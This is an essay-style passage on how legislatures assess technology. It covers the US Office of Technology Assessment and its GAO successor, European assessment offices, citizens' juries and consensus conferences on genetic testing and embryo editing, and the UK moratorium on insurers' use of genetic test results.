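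Effects on decisions are the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe how Congress would have voted without a report. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from a group that wants to revive the office, credits OTA with a part in several laws. It says, for example, that a 1994 report on oil fires in Kuwait helped lead to a 1998 act on medical care for Gulf War veterans. But a report can precede a law on the same subject without causing it. The critics' evidence is no better. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser passed on his colleagues' complaint that most OTA studies ended up gathering dust in a warehouse, but this was an impression rather than a count.

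What Congress did after OTA closed gives a little indirect evidence of the office's value to members. Congress at first turned more often to the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, but an analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service found that its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level. Either members did not miss OTA's studies enough to replace them, or the Academies were a poor substitute because, unlike OTA, they usually recommend a course of action.

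### Why Congress stopped paying for it

In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to shrink the government and began with Congress's own agencies. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on the legislative budget, said that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had done a good job but that other agencies could do the same work. Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who sat on OTA's board, disagreed. He pointed out that the staff of the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, were mostly auditors who had relied on OTA on technical matters.

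Other critics thought OTA too slow. Robert Walker, a Republican who had dissented from the polygraph report and later chaired the House science committee, said that its reports often came well after the decisions. There was also lasting resentment over its work on missile defence. Granger Morgan, a former OTA staff member, wrote in 1995 that the office was small and got lost in the rush to cut spending, but thirty years later he told Duffany (2025), in *Bring back the OTA*, that the missile work had also made it a target. Both explanations are plausible, but OTA's budget was only about $22 million, so saving money can hardly have been the whole reason for closing it. Kunkle adds that OTA had avoided controversy by keeping to what committees requested, which made it easier to argue that another agency could take over. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA and could reopen it just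 by funding it.

### European offices

European offices differ in who chooses their topics and in what they produce. In Germany, a research institute has run the parliament's technology assessment office since 1990, and the parliament's research committee selects the studies. In the European Parliament, a panel of members chooses topics and commissions outside researchers. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, is best known for briefings of a few pages, which suit busy legislators better than a 300-page report. The Dutch Rathenau Institute is the most independent of the four. It is outside parliament, sets its own work programme, makes recommendations and tries to stimulate public debate.

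A permanent office can respond quickly to a new technology. Germany's office published a study of generative AI within about six months of ChatGPT's launch, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. That was fast for a parliamentary study, but millions of people were already using chatbots by then.

Some European offices also consulted ordinary citizens, most famously the Danish Board of Technology, which held consensus conferences. Richard Sclove, an American advocate of this approach, criticised OTA for never learning how to include the informed views of laypeople. Some former OTA staff rejected the charge, and one called the office's process "nothing if not participatory". OTA's panels did include organised groups, but an interest group's representative differs from a member of the public with no stake in the outcome.

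### The American successor

The audit agency, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gradually took over some of OTA's work. In 2002 it completed a trial assessment of biometric technology for border control, with advice from 35 outside experts. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team of 49 people, which had grown to more than 100 by mid-2026. GAO said in September 2025 that it had published close to 40 technology assessments since 2019.

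Its recent work on AI includes an assessment of generative AI's environmental and human effects, published in April 2025, and a two-page briefing on AI agents, published that September. Like OTA, the team offers policy options. The short briefings address the old complaint about slowness, but two pages can only introduce a subject. A legislator deciding whether AI agents should handle asylum claims, for instance, would need to know how well the agents perform on such claims and how well officials do without them.

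The team also has less formal protection than OTA had. No statute requires GAO to have it, and its analysts may have to work on audits as well. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, and GAO's head warned that he would have to reduce investment in science and technology.

All attempts to bring back OTA itself have failed so far. The House voted $6 million for it in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. MeriTalk reported that Senators Ben Ray Luján and Thom Tillis later introduced a bill to revive it, citing AI among their reasons. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount the House had approved in 2019. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that an equivalent office today would cost close to $100 million a year, so $6 million would have paid for little more than a start.

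The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would make GAO's team permanent instead. It would authorise $13.4 million a year for ten years, less than a third of OTA's final budget in today's money. Any member of Congress could request work, whereas OTA served only committees, and the team's director could also start studies under GAO's rules. The bill would guarantee the analysts' research independence but has no equivalent of OTA's bipartisan board. In July 2026 the commission, which Congress set up to advise it, was still looking for sponsors in both chambers.

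### Is it enough to inform?

Supporters of these offices say that legislators who understand a technology make better decisions about it. The polygraph study is good evidence for this. The administration wanted to test employees on a huge scale, and Congress learned in time that nobody had shown that the test worked for screening.

But an office that neither makes the decision nor chooses the question it studies can help only with what that question covers. At the 1983 hearing Kenneth Blaylock, the president of the largest federal employees' union, objected to machines that "intrude into the private lives and thoughts of American citizens". His objection would have been just as strong if OTA had found the polygraph almost perfectly accurate, and OTA's study would not have addressed it. Amsterdam's Participation Council faced the same difficulty with Smart Check.

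The usual reply is that such an office must stay neutral so that both parties can trust it. Horton, a Republican, would have had little reason to join a Democrat's request if he had expected OTA to recommend the Democrats' policy. Peterson's short tenure also suggests that Congress would not have tolerated a more assertive office for long. But neutrality did not protect OTA from accusations of bias over missile defence or from closure in 1995. Sclove also objects that analysts cannot avoid value judgements, since they have to decide which effects to study, and that an office which claims to be objective hides those judgements from its readers.

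The reply is right about recommendations, but it does not justify asking narrow questions. Without recommending anything, analysts can still consider not using the technology as an option, compare the technology with the procedure it would replace, and report the moral objections of the people affected. Graves and Daniel Schuman have proposed a design for a new congressional office that would cover ethics and borrow participatory methods from abroad. This would expose the office to more political attacks, but OTA drew such attacks even when it studied a technical question about missiles.

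Congress would also have to ask for an assessment early enough. Brooks could use OTA's findings because he had stopped the defence department from changing its rules while he waited for them. Without such a halt, a technology may already be in wide use by the time legislators receive even an excellent assessment of it.

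## What happened when citizens were asked about genetic testing?

A genetic test examines a person's DNA for variants that cause a disease or raise the risk of one. The result can matter to the person tested and to relatives, employers and insurers, and some parents use a test to decide whether to continue a pregnancy. In *A Non-Antagonistic Setting, “Authentic Publics” and Moments of Unease*, a study of how European countries govern these tests, Schultz, Braun and Griessler observe that people worry less about the procedure than about how widespread testing might affect society. Scientists have no special authority on that question. Around the turn of the century, governments and researchers in several European countries asked citizens' panels about it, some modelled on a Danish method.

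### The Danish consensus conference

Denmark created its Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to assess new technologies and advise parliament and government. In 1987 the board held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. The name came from the United States, where doctors still use it for meetings at which experts try to agree on a medical issue, but the Danish board gave the experts' role to laypeople.

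*Local steps in an international career* (Seifert, 2006) describes the procedure. The organisers choose about a dozen volunteers, either at random or so that they roughly reflect the population. They look for people who care about the subject but are not politically active on it. The members read background material and decide which questions they want answered and which experts should answer them. They then question the experts, debate among themselves and write a joint report, which they hand to the authorities in public, though politicians have no duty to follow it. The members are meant to control both the questioning and the final debate, because the board wanted to break the dominance of experts.

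By 2005, organisers in 15 other countries had held conferences of this kind. Biotechnology was the subject of 58% of the conferences abroad but about 22% of those in Denmark, and many of the foreign ones took place in the late 1990s, when protests against genetically modified food peaked. Seifert thinks the method owed much of its success abroad to these conflicts, though he does not claim a simple cause. If he is right, some sponsors probably hoped that a panel would calm the public, which is a different aim from letting the public decide.

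Richard Sclove and other advocates of the method credit it with two decisions of the Danish parliament. After the 1987 conference, parliament left animals out of a national research programme on gene technology. After a 1989 conference on using radiation to preserve food, parliament allowed the process only for dried spices. If the conferences led to these decisions, they would be good evidence that lay panels can influence whether a technology is used at all. The timing alone is weak evidence of that, and in 1987 the whole country was already debating biotechnology. Jesper Lassen, whom Seifert quotes, suspected that Denmark's public assessments had worked more "to secure a peaceful introduction of the new biotechnologies" than to shape them.

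The Danish government dissolved the state board in 2011. More than 20 consensus conferences had been held by then, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation. A private foundation took over the board's name and still uses the method, but Denmark no longer has a public body that holds such conferences for parliament.

### Cardiff and the word "before"

The first Welsh citizens' jury met in Cardiff in November 1997. A drug company commissioned it, and the Welsh Institute for Health and Social Care, part of the University of Glamorgan, organised it. That January, Times Higher Education had reported that the jury would consider the "ethical limits" of human genetic engineering. By November the question was much narrower. *Rights or rituals?* (Glasner, 2001) reports that the jurors had to say "what conditions should be fulfilled before" genetic testing for people susceptible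 to common diseases became available on the National Health Service (NHS).

Jurors asked about limits can say that some things should not be done. The Cardiff question was only about what should happen before the tests came, and it presupposed that they would. Jurors could answer "yes, on these conditions" or, by setting demanding conditions, "not yet". A juror who thought the NHS should never offer such tests could say so only by proposing a condition that nobody could meet. The question appears in the title of the Welsh Institute for Health and Social Care's *Report of the citizens' jury on genetic testing for common disorders* (1997) with "widely available" in place of "available". Under that wording, the jury could not object even to a limited introduction.

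Asking jurors about conditions has some merit. If a government has already decided to offer a test, debating whether to offer it wastes the jury's time, and officials can use a list of conditions more easily than a general opinion. But the Cardiff jury's sponsor was a company with commercial interests in the field. A company can present a list of conditions as public consent to the product, even though nobody asked the jurors whether they consented.

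Peter Glasner, a sociologist at the University of the West of England, made several other criticisms. The company had not committed to acting on the recommendations, so the jurors took them to the government's advisory commission on human genetics in London instead. The steering committee, which chose the witnesses, called nobody who opposed genetic testing and nobody from an ethnic minority, although some inherited diseases, such as the blood disorder thalassaemia, mainly affect particular minorities. The jurors asked to hear from a representative of a major religious denomination, but the organisers could not arrange it. One medical witness, a paediatrician, often gave opinions on how the NHS was organised. The moderator steered the jurors towards consensus, and the organisers drafted the recommendations for them to approve.

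Glasner also objected that the jury could not represent Wales. A market research firm had recruited the members by a method he considered fairly sound in principle, but none appeared to come from the country's established ethnic minorities and relatively few had full-time jobs. He concluded that such a jury may amount to "social control disguised as democratic emancipation".

Glasner complained that jurors had lunch with witnesses, which would not happen in a court, but this would do little harm if witnesses from both sides were there. The lack of any opponent was easy to avoid and is a much more serious fault, because the jurors could not weigh a case that nobody put to them. The sponsor's failure to promise anything is a weakness of most citizens' panels, whoever pays for them.

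*Reflections on Citizens' Juries* (Longley and Iredale, 2000) gave a more favourable account of the same event, reporting that the public felt it had moved the debate on genetics forward. Even if it had, that is little evidence that the jury affected any decision. Seifert cites Steve Rayner's warning that almost all evaluations of public participation come from organisers or from social scientists known to favour such methods.

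### How well jurors reason

A citizens' jury in Edinburgh considered whether life insurers should take account of predictive genetic tests, which estimate a healthy person's risk of later disease. *Genetics, insurance and participation* (Bennett and Smith, 2007) studied how the jurors reached their verdict and found that they absorbed complex information, cross-examined witnesses, argued with some subtlety and gave clear reasons for their conclusions. This is evidence against the concern that panel members may not understand genetics well enough to judge it.

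Bennett and Smith see a further advantage in juries. The Edinburgh jurors discussed fairness and trust, which the researchers say policymakers often overlook. Experts can calculate how much a gene adds to an insurer's costs, but whether a person should pay more because of it depends on what is fair. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment left out such considerations when it studied the polygraph.

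Bennett and Smith are much more positive than Glasner, but their findings do not refute him. He objected to the organisers' power over the question, the background papers and the witnesses, not to the Cardiff jurors' ability to reason. Jurors can reason well from one-sided evidence and still reach a one-sided conclusion. The Edinburgh subject also made refusal easy, since insurers can leave test results out of their calculations.

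### Dresden, Copenhagen and Austria

Germany's first nationwide consensus conference took place in Dresden in the autumn of 2001. The federal research ministry initiated it, and the German Hygiene Museum, a museum of health and medicine, organised it. According to the science news service idw, a donors' association for German science also helped to pay for it, and an independent board of academics advised the organisers. The citizens' panel had to assess the opportunities and risks of "genetic diagnosis", a term that covered several uses.

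The museum took care to choose the members fairly, according to Participedia's *Consensus Conference on Genetic Diagnosis (Dresden, Germany)*. It picked 10,000 addresses at random from the population registers of 40 towns and cities, and about 300 people said they were interested. The organisers sorted them into 20 groups by sex, age and employment, and museum visitors drew one name from each group. Nineteen people took part. But about 97% of those approached had not volunteered, and sorting the volunteers by age and occupation cannot show whether they think like the people who didn't.

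The Dresden panel accepted tests that warn people of a disease they may develop, provided privacy was strictly protected. Most members rejected preimplantation genetic diagnosis, in which doctors test embryos created by in vitro fertilisation and transfer only unaffected ones to the womb. Most also rejected stem cell research. The members could accept some uses and refuse others, which the Cardiff question hardly allowed. According to Participedia, the panel's effect on policy is unknown but probably minimal.

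In May 2002 the Danish Board of Technology convened 14 citizens for four days in the Danish parliament building to discuss the ethical, social and economic consequences of genetic testing. Participedia's entry on the conference doesn't record a verdict or any effect. The panel met physically closer to legislators than any of the other panels, but meeting there did not oblige legislators to act.

Austria's 2003 panel shows how organisers can remove the difficult choices before the members meet. The Austrian Council, a powerful advisory committee on research policy, sponsored the panel while running a campaign of 40 projects to improve the public image of science and technology. A public relations agency organised the conference and wanted to learn a technique it might later sell. The organisers considered nuclear energy, traffic congestion and stem cell research but dropped all three as too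 controversial. They chose genetic data, although there was no public debate about it and no pending decision.

The agency invited 4,000 randomly selected people. Of the 105 who applied, the organisers chose 12 by demographic criteria. During two preparatory workshops, the group also set aside prenatal diagnosis, preimplantation diagnosis and stem cells, in this case because it lacked time. The members then questioned experts for two days in June. Their recommendations included psychological counselling for patients with a serious diagnosis, caution about mass screening, strict data protection and a minimum age for voluntary tests.

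They handed the recommendations to the chairman of parliament, who promised to pass them on. Seifert found that parliament never mentioned them. The panel might have had some influence on the one relevant law about to change, which was on reproductive medicine, but it had not considered the topics that bore on that law. The daily newspapers ran only five articles. The sponsor and the organisers still declared the conference a success, and it did meet their own aim, which was to stage a consensus conference that ended in a consensus.

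Austrians had influenced technology policy before in a different way, by openly opposing the government on issues they chose themselves. In the late 1970s, a mass movement stopped the country's first nuclear power plant from operating, and in the 1990s, protests pushed the government to adopt very strict rules on genetically modified crops.

### A refusal that was not on the agenda

In March 2003 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held a one-day forum on genetic testing in London. Just over half of the roughly 250 people who attended were members of the public, and the rest were patients, scientists, health professionals, policymakers and campaigners. The organisers asked them to imagine that within 20 years doctors would read the full DNA of every newborn. The participants worked in groups on ten set questions, such as how to prevent misuse of the results and how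 the testing would affect NHS resources. None of the ten questions was directly about whether doctors should read newborns' full DNA at all.

The groups produced 30 recommendations, and their representatives merged these into ten. According to the Royal Society's *Genetic Testing* (2003), none of the 30 was to prevent the profiling altogether. That proposal reached the final session only because somebody presented it orally, as a minority report. All the participants then voted on it and split 50:50.

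This is probably the clearest evidence from these events that framing affects a result. If nobody had spoken up, the forum would have published ten recommendations for managing genetic testing, and readers might well have taken these as acceptance of the future the organisers had described, which half of the voters wanted to prevent. The vote shows how much opposition a list of conditions can hide, but it cannot show what the British public thought, because the participants came through advertising and interest groups.

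In its summary, the Royal Society recommended against profiling at birth because as many people opposed it as supported it. This puts the burden of proof on those who want the technology. With the opposite default, the same vote would have let profiling proceed. An organiser who wants a panel to make a go/no-go decision should therefore settle before the vote what happens if there is a tie.

### Patients consider embryo editing

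Genome editing changes DNA instead of reading it. If doctors edit an embryo, the person who grows from it can pass the change on to their descendants. British law forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In September 2022 a citizens' jury met near Cambridge for four days to decide whether there were "any circumstances under which a UK Government should consider changing the law" so that doctors could edit embryos to prevent serious genetic conditions.

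The commissioning body, Wellcome Connecting Science, works on public engagement and belongs to the same company as the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a centre for genome research. As in Cardiff, the sponsor had ties to the field. But the members were very different, as all 21 had personal experience of genetic disease. Seven had a genetic condition, nine were parents of someone with one, and five were other close relatives. A patients' organisation advertised for volunteers, and the organisers chose the members from 95 eligible applicants, partly at random, to reflect the people who use NHS genetics clinics. They gave preference to ethnic minorities and people who had considered preimplantation diagnosis.

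The organisers told the jurors to assume that editing would one day be completely accurate. This removed one of the best reasons for saying "not yet", but let the jury focus on whether editing would be right even if it worked.

Unlike the Cardiff jury, this one heard from opponents. Jackie Leach Scully, a bioethicist, argued that society should do more to accommodate disability instead of trying to eradicate it, and Esther Fox, who runs a disability arts programme, argued that editing threatens disabled people's identity. But both spoke by recorded video, Scully because she was in Australia and Fox because of Covid. Others had to answer the jurors' questions about their talks. Mark Sheehan, who argued for embracing the technology, attended in person.

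At the end of the second day, 16 jurors voted yes, two voted no and three did not know. Some then objected that the word "any" made the question leading and hard to answer with a no, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022). They had a point, because a juror voting no had to reject every imaginable circumstance, present or future, while one hypothetical exception was enough for a yes.

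The facilitators replaced the yes/no vote, which had no option for "not yet", with a scale from 0 to 10. In the final vote, 17 jurors chose 8 or higher, which meant that the government should at least consider changing the law with strong guarantees. Two chose 6, for "uncertain but leaning towards yes", and two chose 2, for possibly in the future but not now. The published result was 17 to 4, so it must have counted the two who leaned towards yes as opponents. Nobody chose 0, which meant never, so all 21 jurors answered yes to the original question if it is taken literally, including the two who did not want the law reconsidered at present.

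Support also grew stronger while the jurors deliberated. Five of them chose 9 or 10 on the third day, and 13 did on the fourth, after they had drafted their conditions. The conditions may have reassured them, or the jurors may have influenced one another, but we cannot tell which from the votes.

The jury set out 15 conditions. These included editing only where there was no alternative, a clear framework for deciding which diseases qualified, free access through the NHS, protection from discrimination by insurers and a genuine option to decline. The jury also wanted people with experience of genetic disease to have real influence over any change in the law. Some of the conditions, such as a list of eligible diseases, could serve as conditions for ending the present ban, because people could check whether the government had met them. Others, such as putting equity and diversity at the centre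 of all decisions, are too broad for anyone to say when they have been met.

In *UK Citizens’ Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*, Curato, Parry and van Dijk judged the process ethically sound. Jurors generally found it fair, and most thought they had been asked the right question. The evaluators were not hostile to the method, since they had volunteered and Curato was helping to lead a planned global citizens' assembly on genome editing. They still reported serious weaknesses. Jurors from ethnic minorities tried to raise unequal access to healthcare, but the others took little interest. Three people selected for the jury, all Black British with sickle cell disease or beta thalassaemia, had dropped out through illness. Many jurors found the four days exhausting, and anger peaked on the third day, when they discussed what makes a condition "serious".

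No public authority had commissioned the jury, so none had to reply. The organisers said they were preparing a briefing for policymakers. Two years later, a campaigner for a ban on modifying human heredity complained in a Network23 post, *What’s the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?* (2024), that the briefing was still not available.

### Verdicts and effects compared

Dashes mark unconfirmed details.

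| Panel | Question | Sponsor | Selection and size | Verdict | Promise to act | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, 1997 | "What conditions should be fulfilled before" the NHS offers tests for susceptibility to common diseases? | Drug company | Market research firm recruited the jurors; size — | List of conditions | None | None known; jurors took their report to a government advisory commission |
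| Dresden, 2001 | Open: opportunities and risks of genetic diagnosis | Research ministry and a donors' association | Random invitations, then a draw by group; 19 | Yes to preventive tests with strict privacy; most against embryo testing and stem cell research | — | Probably minimal |
| Copenhagen, 2002 | Open: ethical, social and economic consequences of genetic testing | Danish Board of Technology | Citizens chosen by lot; 14 | — | None; advice only | — |
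| Austria, 2003 | Open: "Genetic data: where from, where to, what for?" | Austrian Council, as part of an image campaign | Random invitations, then demographic criteria; 12 | Counselling, data protection, caution on mass screening | None | None; parliament never discussed it |
| Edinburgh | Should life insurers take account of predictive genetic tests? | — | Lay jurors; size — | Reasoned conclusions that drew on fairness and trust | — | — |
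| Near Cambridge, 2022 | Are there "any circumstances" in which government should consider legalising embryo editing? | Wellcome Connecting Science | Patients and relatives, partly at random; 21 | 17 to 4 for considering a change, with 15 conditions | None | None known by 2024 |

No panel in the table is known to have changed a law or a policy. The usual reason seems to be that the people who convened the panel did not have the power to make the decision, or that there was no decision to make. Incompetence is an unlikely explanation, because panel members generally did what the organisers asked.

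A simpler exercise in Britain had more influence. When British advisory bodies consulted the public on letting parents choose a child's sex to balance their family, the vast majority of replies objected strongly. Schultz and her co-authors report that this led to a clear recommendation against the practice, even though some members of the Human Genetics Commission, the government's advisory body, favoured a more liberal policy. People choose whether to reply to a consultation, and few of those who do will have studied the subject for four days. But the bodies that consulted them were also responsible for advising on the rules.

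### Patients or a cross-section of the public?

The organisers of the 2022 jury had a reasonable case for inviting only patients and their families. These would be the first people offered embryo editing if Britain legalised it, and perhaps the only ones. Sophie Peet of Genetic Alliance UK, which recruited the jurors, said that people with rare diseases are often "drowned out by the general public". Patients and their families also know things that other jurors would have to take on trust, such as what it is like to live with a condition or to go through fertility treatment to avoid passing it on.

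Some of the organisers later had doubts about the format. People often value a citizens' jury because its members have no personal stake and can change their minds more easily. The jurors near Cambridge had a great deal at stake. One told a genetic counsellor about living with "excruciating physical and emotional pain" and asked how much more suffering it would take to change the law. Legislators should hear such testimony, but it would be unfair to expect the juror who gave it to weigh it neutrally against everyone else's interests.

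It is also difficult to say who is affected. Editing embryos concerns people who want children, people who already live with a disease, disabled people in general and descendants who do not yet exist. The jurors disagreed along these lines. Some parents had lost a child and wanted to spare others, while some members with a condition felt that calling it "serious" devalued their lives. One, aged nearly 50, said the condition was a large part of a happy life and that, on most days at least, they would not have it removed. The jury included seven patients and 14 relatives, so the organisers had in effect given one side more seats, though they chose the numbers for other reasons. Choosing who counts as affected is therefore also a way of framing the question.

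Schultz and her co-authors call a panel drawn from a cross-section of the public a "pure public", meaning people who know little about a subject until the organisers teach them. They point out that this creates many opportunities for manipulation, since whoever selects the teachers can predict what the panel will be taught. In Cardiff, people who had never heard of thalassaemia would not have known that none of the speakers had experience of it.

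Much depends on whether the affected people stand to gain or lose. Patients may receive a treatment if embryo editing becomes legal, and most of the 2022 jurors wanted the government to consider legalizing it. The benefit recipients on Amsterdam's Participation Council faced being scored for fraud, and they objected. People who would bear the harm of a technology have a stronger claim to refuse it than its likely beneficiaries have to approve it for everyone else. Embryo editing would alter what later generations inherit and perhaps how society treats disability. A panel made up only of patients is therefore too narrow to settle whether the law should change, but it is well suited to advising on the conditions.

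The two groups can also work together. The Human Genetics Commission consulted a panel of 100 people who had a genetic disorder or a relative with one, and commissioners said that meeting the panel in person helped them prepare a report on reproduction. A Scottish jury in 2017 combined the two groups more closely. It considered whether researchers should have access to the blood samples that Scottish hospitals take from newborn babies. *Feasibility and ethics of using data from the Scottish newborn blood spot* describes how a polling company recruited a cross-section of adults but made sure to include parents of young children and people with a family history of illness. A panel of patients reviewed the briefing materials in advance, and the jurors heard neutral witnesses as well as witnesses for and against access.

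The Scottish question was also better than the one in Cardiff. It asked whether access would be in the public interest "and, if so, under what conditions", so jurors could say no without inventing an impossible condition, or say yes and still set limits. An Australian jury on genome editing, described in *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*, was asked only under what conditions or circumstances the technology might be acceptable. Separating the two parts takes a few extra words and lets readers of the verdict see whether the jurors wanted the technology at all.

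## How have moratoria on new technologies ended?

The Edinburgh jurors considered whether life insurers should take account of predictive genetic tests. British insurers have largely ignored such tests since November 2001, when they and the government agreed to a five-year moratorium. They extended it several times and in 2018 replaced it with a code that has no end date. Australian insurers adopted a similar moratorium in 2019, and the Australian Parliament replaced it with a ban in 2026. Two earlier halts, by contrast, were temporary. Biologists suspended some genetic experiments for about seven months in 1974 and 1975, and the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops from 1998 to 2004.

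### A committee to approve tests one by one

In 1995 many witnesses told the House of Commons science committee that genetic tests would soon have major effects on insurance. The committee wanted insurers to propose acceptable rules within a year and the government to legislate after that. Ministers set up the Human Genetics Advisory Commission instead. In December 1997, soon after the Cardiff jury reported, the commission proposed a two-year moratorium on insurers' use of genetic tests. Ministers rejected the proposal in November 1998, and in April 1999 they created the Genetics and Insurance Committee (GAIC) to examine tests one at a time.

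This was a weak form of case-by-case approval, because ministers let insurers use a test before the committee had ruled on it. Insurers had to show that a test was reliable and that its result affected the likelihood of a claim. The committee had no authority to consider the wider effects on society.

R. Guy Thomas, an actuary at the University of Kent, later used freedom of information requests to find out how the committee was set up. *Genetics and insurance in the United Kingdom 1995–2010* (Thomas, 2012) reports that the idea for the committee came from the industry's trade body, the Association of British Insurers (ABI). Two of the committee's first members were also helping the ABI prepare the applications that the committee would judge. In August 1999 a government official warned of "a real risk to the credibility of GAIC" if its first test did not pass. Thomas was not neutral, having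 opposed the industry's position since the 1990s, but these findings come from official papers.

In October 2000 the committee approved the first application, which concerned Huntington's disease, a rare and usually fatal inherited brain disease. Its chairman, John Durant, said that an abnormal result made a claim on a life policy more likely. According to Insurance Journal's *U.K. Health Dept. OK's Insurers' Use of Genetic Testing* (2000), he also argued that some families would benefit, because a person with a normal result could now get standard rates despite a family history of the disease. Insurers could not make anyone take a test, but they could ask for the results of tests already taken.

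The ABI told BioWorld that nothing would change in practice, because some companies were already asking for results. The health minister, Yvette Cooper, told MPs that another new body, the Human Genetics Commission, would look at the social and ethical issues (Hansard, 2000). The government had therefore let one committee approve the practice before another had considered whether it was acceptable.

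The arrangement failed within months. Critics attacked the evidence for the Huntington's decision, and by March 2001 the committee admitted in its minutes that good, peer-reviewed actuarial evidence on genetic disorders was lacking. Insurers told the Commons science committee that they were using tests GAIC had not approved. MPs also learned that the ABI had dropped four of the tests it had recommended three years earlier because they were no longer relevant or reliable.

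In April 2001 the MPs called for a two-year halt. Mary Francis of the ABI replied that insurers could not "lightly ignore information" showing that an applicant was at much higher risk than most (Insurance Journal, *U.K. Parliament Seeks Ban on Genetic Testing*, 2001). In May the Human Genetics Commission asked for a halt of at least three years, enforced by law. Its chair, Helena Kennedy, accused the insurer Norwich Union of using an unapproved test for breast cancer (Insurance Journal, 2001). In October the government and the ABI agreed on a voluntary five-year moratorium. In return, the government would not bring in restrictive legislation (Hagan, *Insurance companies announce genetic testing halt*).

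### Five years that never ended

The moratorium applied to predictive tests but not to diagnostic tests, which confirm or rule out a disease that a doctor already suspects. Insurers agreed to ignore predictive results for life insurance of up to £500,000. InsureReinsure gives the other limits as £300,000 for critical illness cover, which pays a lump sum on diagnosis of a serious disease, and £30,000 a year for income protection. Above the limits, insurers could use only tests that GAIC had approved. GAIC has only ever approved tests for Huntington's disease, and only for life insurance. The ABI estimated that about 97% of new policies fell below the limits.

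MPs debated the agreement a week before it took effect, and Hansard's *Genetics and Insurance* shows that some already doubted it would lead to a lasting policy. The Liberal Democrat Evan Harris asked, "What will happen after five years?" He wanted a law straight away, partly because the ABI represented only 96% of the industry and the remaining companies could profit by ignoring the moratorium. Oliver Heald, a Conservative, asked whether ministers saw the moratorium as a model for future policy or just as time to think. Jacqui Smith, the health minister, said it would give time to develop "a long-term sustainable policy". She threatened legislation if insurers persistently broke the agreement.

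The only condition for ending the moratorium was therefore a date, 1 November 2006. Nobody specified what the government had to find out by then, or who would choose the policy that followed. Hansard's *Genetics* (2008) records that in March 2005 ministers announced an extension to 2011. Further extensions followed in 2008, to 2014, and in April 2011, to 2017. Life Insurance International wrote of the 2011 extension that a final decision had "again been put on long-term hold".

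By then the end date was causing a problem. Someone who took a genetic test during the moratorium, expecting to keep the result private, could not undo the test if they wanted insurance after the moratorium expired. The health minister Anne Milton (2012) responded by promising that consumers would always have at least three years' warning. This was fair to people who had relied on the agreement, but it also made the agreement harder to end. *UK Moratorium on Use of Genetic Tests by Insurers Extended* (Brice, 2015) reported a further extension to 2019 with no significant changes.

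In October 2018 the government and the ABI dropped the end date. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2018) keeps the same limits and exception for Huntington's disease, and the two sides review it every three years. According to a statement quoted in Saville's *Genetic testing results will not be used against customers*, the lack of an end date "does not mean the agreement is permanent". The code rests on an agreement rather than a law, so it is still not a ban, though the ABI requires its members to comply and most other insurers have signed up.

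The UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026), the latest three-yearly review, found the code largely fit for purpose. The government had received no application to add another disease in more than 20 years. The life insurance limit was still £500,000, and 93% of new life policies in 2024 were below it. Rising prices and incomes will push more policies over a fixed limit, although for now this affects only people who have taken a predictive test for Huntington's disease.

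After the review, the government added a sentence to the code requiring officials to take account of relevant research and ethical considerations when an insurer applies to add a disease. GAIC had no such duty in 1999, and the moratorium had been in place for more than 24 years before the government added one.

### The flood of tests that never came

In the late 1990s the insurers and the government expected GAIC to approve several tests quickly, but it approved only the first. The ABI applied in December 2000 to use tests for Alzheimer's disease, breast cancer and ovarian cancer. GAIC never gave a decision, and the ABI eventually withdrew the applications. Insurers said for several years that they would apply again but never did, and the government disbanded the committee in 2009.

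Thomas concludes that almost everyone had overestimated how much genetic tests would matter to insurance. The industry lost interest, he says, partly because genetic prediction of disease improved much more slowly than people had expected. Studies of the insurance market also found that ignoring test results would rarely raise average prices by more than 1%, whereas the six cheapest quotes for the same customer typically differed by 20% or more. Insurers may also have feared that regulators who demanded rigorous evidence about genes would demand it for other practices. In the 1980s, for instance, some insurers had used a man's occupation to guess whether he was gay and therefore, in their view, likely to contract HIV.

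The moratorium itself may be part of the explanation. Once insurers had agreed to ignore results for about 97% of policies, a new approval would have helped them with only the remaining 3%, which was hardly worth a public argument. We cannot separate this effect from a lack of interest in the tests using Thomas's history. But insurers repeatedly agreed to extend the moratorium, and if hidden test results had been costing them a lot of money, they would have had a strong reason to press for lower limits or an end to the agreement.

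The Royal Society recorded the geneticist Peter Harper's argument in 1997 that existing genetic tests would have minimal impact on life insurance, because only a small group of severe diseases that appear late in life posed a real problem. The moratorium added little to this knowledge, but it gave insurers and ministers time to find out that Harper was right without anyone having to concede publicly.

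### Customers who know more than their insurer

The main argument against any ban comes from insurers, who call the problem adverse selection. Suppose a woman learns from a test that she is three times as likely as average to die within ten years. If her insurer cannot ask about the test, she can buy a large policy at the ordinary price. When enough customers do this, the insurer has to raise its prices, healthier customers leave, and those who remain cost even more to insure. Life insurers are especially vulnerable because they usually set the terms once, at the start, and may receive a claim up to 50 years later. Other customers could also reasonably feel that they were paying for information someone had hidden.

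Thomas replies that few people would find this gamble attractive. If the ordinary customer has a 2% chance of dying within ten years and the woman has a 6% chance, she gets a bargain, but there is still a 94% chance that she will lose her premiums. She may well buy enough insurance to protect her family, as other people do, but she has little reason to buy far more. By his own reasoning, the gamble becomes more attractive when a payout is likely. Huntington's disease is therefore the insurers' best case, because most people who carry the mutation eventually become ill.

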